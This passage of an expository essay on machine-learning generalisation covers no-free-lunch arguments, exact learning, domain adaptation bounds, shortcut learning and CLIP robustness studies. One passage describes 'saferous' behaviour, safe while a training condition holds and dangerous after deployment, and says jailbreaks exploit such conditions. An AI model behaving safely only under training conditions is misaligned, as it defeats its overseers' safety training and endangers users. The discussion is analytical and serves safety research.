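Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state the general result in a form that needs only counting. Take $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible answers, and suppose the learner has the right answers for $m$ of the inputs. Exactly $k^{n-m}$ rules fit those answers. For any input outside the training set, each of the $k$ answers comes from exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of these rules. If all possible rules count as equally likely, the chance that a given answer is right is therefore

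$$\frac{k^{n-m-1}}{k^{n-m}} = \frac{1}{k}.$$

Averaged over all possible rules, every learner does exactly as well on unseen inputs as a blind guess. This holds for the best neural network and for a program that always gives the same answer.

It is a strong assumption that all possible worlds count equally. In almost all of those worlds, two messages that differ by one comma are no more likely to share a label than two unrelated ones. Real mail is not like that, so the theorem does not predict that learning will fail in practice, although some writers also use it to argue against the very idea of general intelligence. It does show that when learning succeeds on unseen inputs, it succeeds partly because of an assumption that did not come from the data.

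Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the numbers 0 to 18 as both inputs and answers, where arithmetic wraps round after 18. The data are that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. What does 0 give? Most people would say 0, on the rule $f_1(x) = x$. But the rule

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

also fits all three cases, and it gives 9. In all, about 288 quintillion rules fit, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0.

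The rule $f_1$ belongs to a family of 361 straight-line rules $a_1x + a_0$, and $f_2$ belongs to a family of 361 rules of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. Fewer candidates mean a smaller margin of error, but these families are the same size, so the margin is the same for both and gives no reason to prefer $f_1$. Learning theory provides a reason to choose a small family, but no way to tell which small family contains a good rule.

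Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past experience, such as the frequent success of straight lines, does not settle the choice, because learning which rules tend to work is itself a learning problem. Its examples are whole past problems, and the same counting applies to them. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature follows a fixed rule and survives a day only if its rule gives the right answer to that day's input. If the first creatures carry rules picked evenly from all possible ones, those that survive three days still have only a 1 in 19 chance of surviving the fourth. Selection improves the odds only if some rules were more common than others at the start.

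### "At least" and "greater than"

The no-free-lunch theorem needs a huge number of possible worlds, most of them absurd. György and colleagues get a related result from just two sensible rules. They judge a rule $f$ by its expected loss on the worst input instead of its average over a distribution:

$$L^*(f) = \sup_{x}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x), y) \mid x\right].$$

When every input has a single right answer and the loss counts mistakes, $L^*$ is 0 for a rule that is right everywhere and 1 for a rule that makes even one mistake. *Exact learning* means finding a rule with $L^* = 0$. György and colleagues show that $L^*$ also equals the rule's highest average error under any distribution of inputs, provided the right answers stay the same. Exact learning therefore produces a rule that makes no errors under any covariate shift.

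Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose the right rule is one of a known set of candidates and the examples are random draws from a distribution $\rho$. Let $p$ be the smallest probability, over all pairs of candidates, that the two disagree on an input drawn from $\rho$. Then for any learner given fewer than $1/(2p)$ examples, there is at least one candidate that, if it is the right rule, the learner fails to identify with probability at least 1/4.

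To prove this, suppose two candidates disagree on a random training input with probability $p$. The probability that none of the $n$ examples is an input on which they disagree is $(1-p)^n$, which is at least $1 - np$ and so more than 1/2 when $n < 1/(2p)$. When no example is such an input, the training data are identical whichever candidate is right. The learner then gives the same output in both cases, and that output is wrong in at least one of them. The two probabilities of failure therefore add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4.

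Now suppose each input is a pair of 50-digit binary numbers. One rule answers yes if the left number is at least as large as the right one, and the other answers yes only if it is strictly greater. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which has probability $2^{-50}$ for uniformly random inputs. Any learner with fewer than $2^{49}$ examples, about 563 trillion, therefore fails on one of the two rules with probability at least 1/4.

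This failure is harmless on average. A program that used the wrong rule on a million random pairs per second would make a mistake about once in 36 years. But it would be wrong on every tie, and ties are common in ordinary work. For example, a shop that checks whether customers have paid at least the amount due mostly handles exact payments. If 90% of customers pay the exact sum, the program's error rate is 90%, although no feasible test on random pairs would have detected the fault.

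The example also shows that complete support in the training distribution should reassure a developer only so far. Uniform sampling gives every pair of numbers the same chance of being drawn, so its support is complete, but the sample can decide between the remaining candidates only if it includes inputs on which they disagree.

György and colleagues show that many standard learners cannot favor "at least" over "greater than". Swapping the two numbers in every pair and reversing every answer turns "at least" into "greater than". An ordinary fully connected network, started from random weights, treats all input positions alike and is not biased toward yes or no, so it is as likely to mistake "at least" for "greater than" as the reverse. The same minimum number of examples therefore applies to this network even when it is learning only "at least". György and colleagues report a similar result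 for transformers, the type of network behind language models. A learner with a built-in bias could escape the bound, but someone would have to choose that bias.

### Chosen examples

A teacher who knows the rule can settle what the training data leave undecided with one example, a pair of equal numbers with its correct answer. György and colleagues prove a more general result for linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. A teacher can convey any such rule on $d$ binary digits exactly with at most $2d + 2$ well-chosen examples. For two 50-digit binary numbers, that is at most 202 examples instead of hundreds of trillions.

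The 202 examples suit only one kind of learner, a maximum-margin classifier, which puts the boundary between yes and no as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. György and colleagues expect a neural network to do badly with so few. Even for the maximum-margin classifier, gradient descent approached the exact rule extremely slowly in their simulation. They add that more powerful learners need larger teaching sets, which may be infeasible to compute.

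A teaching set is a fixed collection of labelled examples, and learning from it is ordinary supervised learning. This weakens the premise, because a finite dataset can determine the right answer everywhere if someone picks the examples well and the learner suits them. Choosing such examples is realistic for arithmetic or logic, because people already know the rule. But nobody has an exact rule for recognising a cat or assessing a sick patient, so nobody can work out which examples would teach it.

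György and colleagues also suggest that a learner could ask for the answer to an input it chooses, or ask a teacher for a case that its current rule gets wrong, though its data would then no longer be fixed in advance. Alternatively, a separate verifier could reject wrong answers. They also consider whether developers who keep patching failures might eventually assemble a teaching set by accident. Confirming this would be difficult, because fully checking even the two-number comparison would mean testing $2^{100}$ inputs.

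*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any set of more than two yes-or-no rules on infinitely many inputs, and any number of training examples, the training inputs can be chosen so that every learner fails to identify at least one of the rules. Among any three of the rules, at least two agree on each input, because there are only two possible answers. One of the three pairs must therefore agree on infinitely many inputs, and a training set made up only of those inputs cannot distinguish the two rules in that pair.

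Unlike the no-free-lunch theorem, this result does not assume that all worlds are equally likely, and it needs only three rules. But it lets an adversary pick the training set. Yang and colleagues also list positive results for cases where the training inputs have a helpful order. One concerns finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and remember only which of a fixed number of states they are in. If the right rule is an automaton with at most $q$ states, the answers for all strings up to length $2q - 2$ determine it for strings of every length. With ten states and strings of zeros and ones, the answers for 524,286 strings determine the answers for all longer ones.

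Here the training data do determine answers far outside the training set, but this requires knowing beforehand that ten states are enough and having every short string. For another family of rules, the linear context-free grammars, no computable formula gives a sufficient length for the training strings. Yang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee applies to a particular set of rules and a particular way of dividing cases into seen and unseen, so a proof about longer inputs does not apply to, for example, harder theorems.

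### How much a shift can cost

If the seen and unseen cases have to be related, it would be useful to measure how closely. Domain adaptation, a branch of learning theory, studies this for a learner with many labelled examples from an old source and few or none from a new one. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an office spam filter that its owner installs on a home computer, where it may classify personal messages as spam.

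The best-known result is due to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). With $P$ for the old source and $Q$ for the new one, every rule $f$ in the learner's set of candidates satisfies

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

The first term on the right is the error on old mail. The second, $\tfrac{1}{2}d(P,Q)$, is the largest difference, over all pairs of candidate filters, between how often the two filters disagree on old mail and how often they disagree on new mail. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of errors on old and new mail that any single candidate achieves.

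To prove the inequality, let $f^*$ be the candidate with the lowest total. On new mail, $f$ is wrong only where $f^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new mail exceeds their rate on old mail by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(P,Q)$. On old mail, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

In the earlier example of the new customer, two filters that always disagree on Portuguese mail and agree on everything else differ on 2% of the old mail and 40% of hers. If the mail in each language is otherwise the same, no pair of filters has a larger gap between these two rates, so the second term is 38 points. If the best joint filter misfiles 1% of old mail and 2% of new mail, $\lambda$ is 3 points. A filter with a 3% error on old mail is then guaranteed to have an error of at most 44% on new mail, compared with its actual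 error of 21%.

A filter that had learned Portuguese well from a larger archive misclassified only about 3% of the same new mail. Its bound is still about 43%, because the 38 points depend on the mail and the set of candidates, not on what this filter has learned. The bound is therefore valid but can be far above the actual error, so a high value does not prove that a filter will fail.

A low value is also hard to obtain. Unlabelled messages from both sources are enough to estimate the second term if the set of candidates is suitably limited, but $\lambda$ depends on the correct labels for the new mail, which the owner doesn't have. Redko and colleagues classify most of the bounds in their survey as containing a term of this kind that nobody can estimate.

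Ben-David, Lu and colleagues showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010) that a learner with labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones has no general guarantee if only the divergence between them is small, or if only the joint error is small. This holds even under covariate shift.

A small joint error is not enough, as the earlier mail example shows. The old mail contains no Portuguese, and the two candidate rules differ on every Portuguese message and nowhere else. The correct rule makes no errors on either source, so $\lambda$ is zero. The learner receives the same data whichever rule is correct, so its error rates on Portuguese in the two cases add up to 100%, and in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time.

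A filter can also fail on new mail when the divergence is small. Suppose the messages are numbered so that the old ones, all spam, have even numbers and the new ones, all honest, have odd numbers. Suppose also that the only candidate filters are those that mark everything above some number as spam. Two such filters disagree on a stretch of consecutive numbers, which contains nearly equal shares of the old and new mail, so the divergence is close to zero. Yet the filter that fits the old mail perfectly wrongly marks every new message as spam. This happens because $\lambda$ is close to 100%, which cannot be determined from the old labels.

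Engineers often try to reduce the divergence by training a network to represent old and new cases in the same way. But the network may match Portuguese spam with honest English mail. The two sources then look alike, but the filter labels Portuguese spam as honest and honest Portuguese mail as spam.

### Shortcuts in trained networks

Trained networks also learn *shortcuts*, rules that rely on features that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known example. The researchers trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York came from patients with pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The model trained on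 both systems' images had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.82 on images from a third system, in Indiana.

A network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system had produced an image. Because pneumonia was about 30 times as common in one system as in the other, ranking the images by hospital system alone would have given an AUC of about 0.86 on the combined data. The drop in Indiana fits the idea that the network relied partly on such clues, though Indiana's patients differed in other ways too.

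D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named the broader problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained sets of networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start the training. The networks in a set scored almost the same on the usual test, but their scores varied more on altered data, such as blurred or pixelated photographs. The standard procedure of training, testing and keeping the best scorer could not distinguish between these networks.

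An epidemic is a simple example of underspecification, and D'Amour and colleagues also use one. A forecaster with only early case counts can estimate little more than the growth rate, which is the infection rate minus the recovery rate. Infection and recovery rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per day give the same early growth as rates of 0.5 and 0.3, so both pairs fit the early counts equally well. In the standard textbook model, however, the first pair leads to a peak with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 9%.

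Later work found similar behaviour in transformers that learn logic puzzles. A puzzle lists facts and rules, such as "frail" and "if frail then grumpy", and asks whether a conclusion follows. György and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2023) that used two methods to generate such puzzles. Both methods cover the whole range of puzzles and differ only in how often each kind appears. A network trained to near-perfect accuracy on puzzles from one method did not reach that accuracy on puzzles from the other.

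György and colleagues then trained their own network on puzzles from one method, with the reasoning written out step by step. It correctly answered essentially all new puzzles from that method and 99.9% of those from the other. A network that must answer at once can use overall features of a puzzle, whereas one that writes out the steps only has to learn to apply a single rule correctly. This is the most encouraging of these results for supervised learning, because the only change needed was a better set of worked examples. The network still fell short of exact learning, and training it required someone who could write out the correct steps.

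### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

The main reply to the premise relies on inductive bias, particularly a preference for simple rules, which seems to suit the world. A learner with this preference chooses $f_1(x) = x$ over the cubic alternative without further data.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, takes this idea as far as it will go. Treat every possible computer program as a predictor, and give a program of length $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. The prediction is the weighted mixture of them all. If program $i$ gives the data a probability $\nu_i$, the mixture gives them a probability of at least $2^{-\ell_i}\nu_i$. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss, measured in bits, satisfies

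$$L_{\text{mixture}} \le L_i + \ell_i.$$

If a 100-bit program predicts the data well, the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits more than that program's, no matter how much data there is.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make $f_2$ shorter than $f_1$. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and replace simplicity with accessibility. A rule is accessible if a short program can find or compute it using all the information the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet*, for instance, is long but accessible because a short command can download it. They prove that another predictor can substantially outperform this version of Solomonoff induction only if its code contains additional information about the data, and that no small program can create such information from nothing.

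This is a strong result about what any method could achieve, but Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure that their ideal predictor will be accurate, only that no realistic alternative will be much better. No computer can run the predictor, and the guarantee covers the logarithmic loss, which rewards hedging. If mistakes are simply counted instead, an adversary can construct a sequence on which the predictor gets every bit wrong.

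Whether real networks have a similar bias is partly an open question. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a wide network with random weights is disproportionately likely to compute a rule that a much narrower network could compute. Other researchers have trained networks on data from random programs to approximate Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues call such evidence preliminary and leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs and persists under practical training methods.

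Even a perfect preference for simplicity would not resolve all the earlier examples. "At least" and "greater than" are about equally short in any ordinary programming language, so a preference for the simpler rule hardly helps to choose between them. Sometimes the shortcut is the simpler rule. Ebtekar and colleagues mention image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. Detecting water probably takes a shorter program than recognising a duck's bill and feet.

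Exceptions in the training data can overcome this preference. Suppose 5% of the birds are in the wrong place, such as a duck in a wood. A rule that relies on the background then loses about 0.29 bits per photograph, or roughly 1,400 bits over 5,000 photographs. A rule that always recognises the birds themselves correctly is therefore preferred if its program is less than 1,400 bits longer. With 50,000 photographs, it can be up to 14,000 bits longer. But if every duck in the collection is on water, both rules fit perfectly, and more photographs of the same sort will never change the preference. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that if even the ideal predictor would rely on the background, engineers should look for the information that makes people choose differently, because the learning algorithm is not at fault.

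Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI safety. Suppose developers train a model on safe answers, and some condition holds throughout training but stops holding once people use the model. They coin the word "saferous" for behaviour that is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every training example of safe behaviour is equally an example of saferous behaviour. They suggest that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work by changing such a condition.

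Simplicity favours "safe" if the exception takes extra code to describe. If it takes ten extra bits, the ideal predictor starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of "safe". Another million safe answers in the same circumstances leave those odds unchanged, because both rules predict them equally well. To improve the odds, the developers have to train in circumstances where the condition fails, so they must first think of the condition.

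## Whether more data or special training methods close the gap

A defender of supervised learning can reply that nobody needs to anticipate every condition if the training set is large and varied enough. A dataset gathered from the whole web contains Portuguese mail and ducks in woods, although nobody planned to include them. If almost nothing lies outside the data, it hardly matters in practice that no finite dataset comes from the right distribution. Much of the evidence on this reply comes from image classifiers, because researchers can train hundreds of them and compare how each does on ordinary and unusual pictures.

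### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, to the best neural networks of the time. They plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on new cases from its training distribution on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on cases from a shifted distribution on the vertical axis.

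The points usually lay close to a straight line. They could have scattered widely, since the bounds from domain adaptation theory limit only how far apart the two accuracies can be. For 219 ImageNet models tested on the re-created ImageNet test set, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%.

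The line is straight only on a stretched scale. One common choice replaces an accuracy $a$ with

$$\operatorname{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a},$$

which spreads out the values near 0 and 100%. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% is as large a step as going from 50% to 67%. Miller and colleagues used a close relative of it, the probit.

Under some shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar data does not predict its accuracy on new data. In one test, models were trained on tissue samples from breast cancer patients at several hospitals, then tested on samples from a hospital left out of training. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at the new one.

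### Reading the plot

Two models from the ImageNet re-creation are enough to sketch the line for that shift: AlexNet, which fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model, which fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The straight line through these two points on the logit scale is

$$\operatorname{logit}(a_{\text{new}}) \approx 0.91\,\operatorname{logit}(a_{\text{old}}) - 0.48.$$

A model with 75% accuracy on the old test set has a logit of 1.10. The line gives a logit of 0.52 on the new set, or about 63% accuracy, so an ordinary model at this level should lose about 12 points.

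*Effective robustness* is a model's height above this line. If $\beta$ is the function that turns old accuracy into expected new accuracy, then

$$\rho(f) = a_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(a_{\text{old}}(f)).$$

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, lost only about 6 points on the re-created set. A CLIP model with 75% on the old set would then score 69% on the new one, and its effective robustness would be the 6 points by which it beats the 63% predicted by the line. A model can be more accurate than CLIP and still have a lower effective robustness. The best ordinary model gets 72.2% of the new images right, but its effective robustness is zero because it lies on the line.

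Adding data from the same source keeps a model on the same line. Miller and colleagues trained networks on random subsets containing between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and all of them lay on the same line as networks trained on the full set. Longer training and larger networks had the same effect. This partly supports the defender, because accuracy on shifted images rises. On the sketched line, when accuracy on the old set rises from 75% to 85%, accuracy on the new set rises from 63% to 75%. But the gap narrows only as the model approaches perfect accuracy on familiar images, and reaching 90% on the new set would take about 95% on the old one.

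### Why CLIP was above the line

CLIP learned from 400 million images and the captions that accompanied them on the web. It has one network for images and one for text, trained with a contrastive loss to give an image and its own caption similar representations, and an image and another image's caption different ones. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and the program selects the caption whose representation is closest to the picture's. In the broad sense, CLIP's training is supervised learning on a fixed dataset, with captions as targets.

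CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so its robustness could have come from the amount of data, the choice of images, the captions or the loss. Fang and colleagues ruled out the amount of data because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset does not change effective robustness.

To test whether captions improve robustness, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one set of models on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary category labels. On a plot of accuracy under distribution shift against standard accuracy, both sets lay on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Training that started from the language network OpenAI had trained on 400 million captions raised accuracy but not effective robustness, which is accuracy under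 shift beyond what standard accuracy predicts.

The team then ran the reverse test, keeping the varied images and removing most of the language. A CLIP model trained on YFCC, a collection of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, reached 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on shifted test sets. The team trained a second network on the images alone, teaching it to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it further on 1.7 million of the images, labelled by a simple text search of the captions for category names. This network scored 35.7% and 18.8%, and its effective robustness was close to CLIP's.

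Other explanations also failed. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet's own images produced little or no effective robustness. In over a hundred trials, rewording the captions used for classification increased effective robustness only by reducing accuracy. Replacing some of the model's answers with random guesses could have the same effect.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its training distribution. Captions helped indirectly, by letting OpenAI use a wide variety of images without paying anyone to label them. This is encouraging for defenders of supervised learning, because a different fixed dataset produced robustness that years of work on new algorithms had not. The finding does not establish what the more varied dataset contributed.

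### Which line to measure from

How far CLIP sits above the line depends on which model's training distribution is used to measure in-distribution accuracy. Suppose one spam filter is trained on English mail and another on a mixture of English and Spanish. If both are equally accurate on English, the second will probably do better on Portuguese, so it looks more robust. But if both are equally accurate on Spanish, the first may do better on Portuguese and look more robust, because it must be an excellent English filter to match the second on Spanish.

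Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found this reversal in real models. At equal ImageNet accuracy, models trained on YFCC were more accurate on shifted data than models trained on ImageNet. When the models were instead compared at equal accuracy on held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models mostly did better on shifted data.

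Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both familiar accuracies at once, which replaces the line with a plane:

$$\operatorname{logit}(a_{\text{new}}) = w_1\operatorname{logit}(a_1) + w_2\operatorname{logit}(a_2) + b.$$

Effective robustness is then a model's height above the plane. The table shows average results for 14 models trained on images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures similar to CLIP's training data.

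| Shifted test set | Height above the ImageNet line | Height above the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Re-created ImageNet test set | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| Artworks and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 9.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Black-and-white sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 8.7 points | −1.1 points |
| Objects in odd positions and settings (ObjectNet) | 4.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Average | 6.0 points | 0.0 points |

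For models trained on YFCC, the average height fell from 2.6 points to 0.8. A plane can fit any set of points at least as well as a line, so some improvement was bound to happen. But the method also worked on downloaded LAION-trained models that Shi and colleagues had not used in the fit. Their average height fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although it was still 7.5 points on the artworks.

This result is compatible with the experiments of Fang and colleagues. Both teams trace CLIP's success to its data, and neither denies that it recognises more sketches than an ImageNet model does, but Shi and colleagues deny that it handles shift better. They also admit that sketches may already be familiar to a model trained on the web, which complicates the test. If LAION contains many sketches, the second accuracy in the formula already partly measures skill with sketches, so it is unsurprising that the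 plane predicts that skill.

### Taking the sketches out

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) checked this directly by removing the familiar pictures and training the model again. They started with about 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet's training images. For each sketch in the test set, they found the closest ImageNet picture and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, and left no training image more similar to a test sketch than the closest one in ImageNet.

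Accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. The retrained model scored 68% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and a model trained on ImageNet with that score would be expected to recognise about 14% of the sketches, about 31 points less than the retrained model did. The researchers concluded that near-copies of test images were not the main reason for CLIP's success, and suggested that CLIP had learned more general features because its dataset was large and diverse.

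However, they had deleted only the closest matches. Sketches of other animals and objects remained in the training data, and these may have been enough for a network to learn how line drawings relate to photographs. Removing every sketch would have required a program that could reliably recognise them, and in 2023 the team thought it was unclear which images should count as sketches. For example, a photograph of a mug with a small sketch printed on it is hard to classify.

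For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural pictures, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on part of the LAION labels and used these classifiers to extract 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions from LAION. By their count, renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the training set left after the 2023 deletions.

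Researchers trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images and tested it on collections from which they had also removed misplaced pictures.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural pictures, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

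Without renditions in training, the model lost more than half its accuracy on them. The team estimated that the random selection contained between 8% and 14% renditions, or roughly 4.5 to 8 million images, along with many ambiguous ones. Even at the strict setting used, the classifier may have mislabeled about 2% of the pictures it marked as natural, or a million images, so the accuracy on renditions after training only on natural pictures could be below 17.8%.

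The loss hardly changed when the team varied the training sets between 4 million and 57 million images. At every size, the model trained on natural pictures had about 40% of the other model's accuracy on most sets of renditions. The team expects the same at larger scales, but they are extrapolating from fairly small models, and today's large image models learn from far more data.

Even so, the more natural pictures a model trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. This partly supports the defender's position, because a broad dataset reduces the number of examples needed to fill each new gap, but someone still has to supply those examples.

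### Generalising to a shift and training on it

The experiments distinguish two kinds of generalisation that can produce the same test score. A model generalises to a shift if it does well on kinds of case that its training data lacked, as when a model trained on ImageNet recognises sketches. If the training data included those kinds, the model only had to generalise in the ordinary way. Most of CLIP's advantage on sketches comes from ordinary generalisation, from the sketches in its training data to other sketches.

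For many users, the difference doesn't matter. Someone who wants to sort a museum's drawings needs a model that works on drawings, regardless of how it learned to do so. The practical objection to the premise therefore holds wherever people have recorded plenty of examples and the right answers stay the same. A web-scale dataset limits the mismatch to things that nobody has recorded or that appear too rarely to learn from.

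The difference matters for a general agent, which must also handle situations nobody has recorded. High scores on sketches are weak evidence that CLIP would cope with a new kind of image, because its training included millions of sketches and other renditions. A 2023 study by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues also supports this. They trained CLIP on only the 100 million LAION images most similar to six standard test sets. The result roughly matched a model trained on twice as many images, so the less similar half had contributed little to the scores.

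Bigger datasets also make such tests harder to interpret. Researchers designed the sketch and artwork collections to be unfamiliar to models trained on ImageNet, but they are familiar to models trained on web-scale datasets. Shi and colleagues' method can correct for this only if the training distribution is known, so it cannot be applied to models with private training data, including OpenAI's original CLIP. Similarly, when a language model trained on undisclosed text solves an unusual problem, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the text contained similar problems.

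### Training for what stays the same

If nobody has collected examples of the conditions missing from the training data, a better training method might get more out of the examples that exist. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes the best-known such method, IRM. The paper illustrates the problem with a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the green or sandy background and then fails on cows at the beach.

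Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass differs between the two countries, but a cow's shape identifies it equally well in both. Engineers usually pool data from all sources before training, which hides this difference. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the sources separate, as "environments", and looks for features whose relation to the answer is the same in all of them.

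Ordinary training does not by itself find relationships that hold when conditions change, as a small example shows. Suppose ice-cream sales depend on temperature, with some random variation, and the number of wrappers in the park's bins depends on sales. With the numbers that Arjovsky and colleagues use for an example of this form, the best formula for estimating sales from temperature and wrappers puts 91% of its weight on wrappers in one environment and 95% in another. Such a formula works well until the town changes how often it empties the bins. A formula based on temperature alone is less accurate at first but keeps working after the change. Training to minimize error in the worse of the two environments does not find the temperature-only formula either, because it amounts to ordinary training with different weights on the two environments.

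The standard test of IRM, described in *Fishr* (2021), a paper on a related method, uses coloured handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so a rule based on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. The colour matches the label in 90% of cases in the first training environment, 80% in the second and only 10% in the test. A rule based on colour is therefore right about 85% of the time in training, so a learner that simply minimises its training error will rely on colour, even though that rule is right only 10% of the time in the test.

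IRM detects the problem through the model's confidence. A model that goes by colour and is always 85% confident is too cautious in the first environment and too confident in the second. With shape, a confidence of 75% is right in both. The practical version of the method turns this into a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\left\| \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\right\|^2 \right).$$

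Here $\Phi$ is the model, $R^e$ is its expected loss in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The number $w$ multiplies all the model's outputs and stays fixed at 1. The gradient measures how fast the loss would change if the outputs were scaled up or down. It is zero when the model's confidence is right for that environment, so the penalty is zero for the shape rule and nonzero in both environments for the colour rule.

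Critics soon found cases where IRM does not work. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reverses the roles of colour and shape in the digit test, so that colour is the stable feature, and reports that the practical version of IRM then fails. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes another variant in which each label has two colours, split 60 to 40 in one environment and 40 to 60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training there. Converting the images to grey worked perfectly, but that requires knowing in advance that colour is irrelevant.

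Even a perfect version of invariant risk minimization (IRM) would need environments in which the misleading feature varies, just as a bird classifier needs some photographs of ducks away from water. IRM can make good use of a small variation, but developers still have to collect data that contain it.

### A fair comparison with ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for learning from several domains and predicting in a new one, often testing them with different datasets, networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on the same tests, using a system called DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both helped develop one of them, IRM. Others tried to match the features of different domains or gave extra weight to domains with large errors. The baseline was ordinary training on all the pooled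 data.

The tests covered seven image collections, each divided into domains. PACS, for instance, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held back one domain at a time, trained networks on the rest, and tested them on that domain. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

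Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the special methods across the collections. It also beat the best previously published results on four of them, including 85.7% accuracy against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects. Part of its lead over published results came from the larger networks in DomainBed, since most earlier work on PACS had used a smaller one. The comparison with the special methods is fairer because every method in DomainBed used the same network and received the same amount of tuning.

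Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also pointed out that every such method has settings, such as the strength of IRM's penalty, that researchers must choose without data from the new domain. Choosing the settings that work best on the training domains assumes that the new domain is similar to them. Holding back each training domain in turn assumes that the new domain will differ from the training domains in the same way as they differ from one another. Choosing on the new domain itself uses information that would not be available in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider choosing the settings a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and they regard any method that does not specify how to do it as incomplete.

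That result covers methods from 2020, and a later method has done somewhat better. Shi and colleagues tested WiSE-FT, which trains a CLIP model further on ImageNet and then averages its parameters from before and after that training. For models first trained on LAION, its average effective robustness was 4.7 points above their plane, compared with 2.0 for further training without averaging. On sketches it reached 10.2 points. Shi and colleagues do not count this as a proven gain, because it is unclear what the training distribution of an averaged model is. Even if the gain is real, the method starts from a model already trained on broad data.

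### Foundation models for tables

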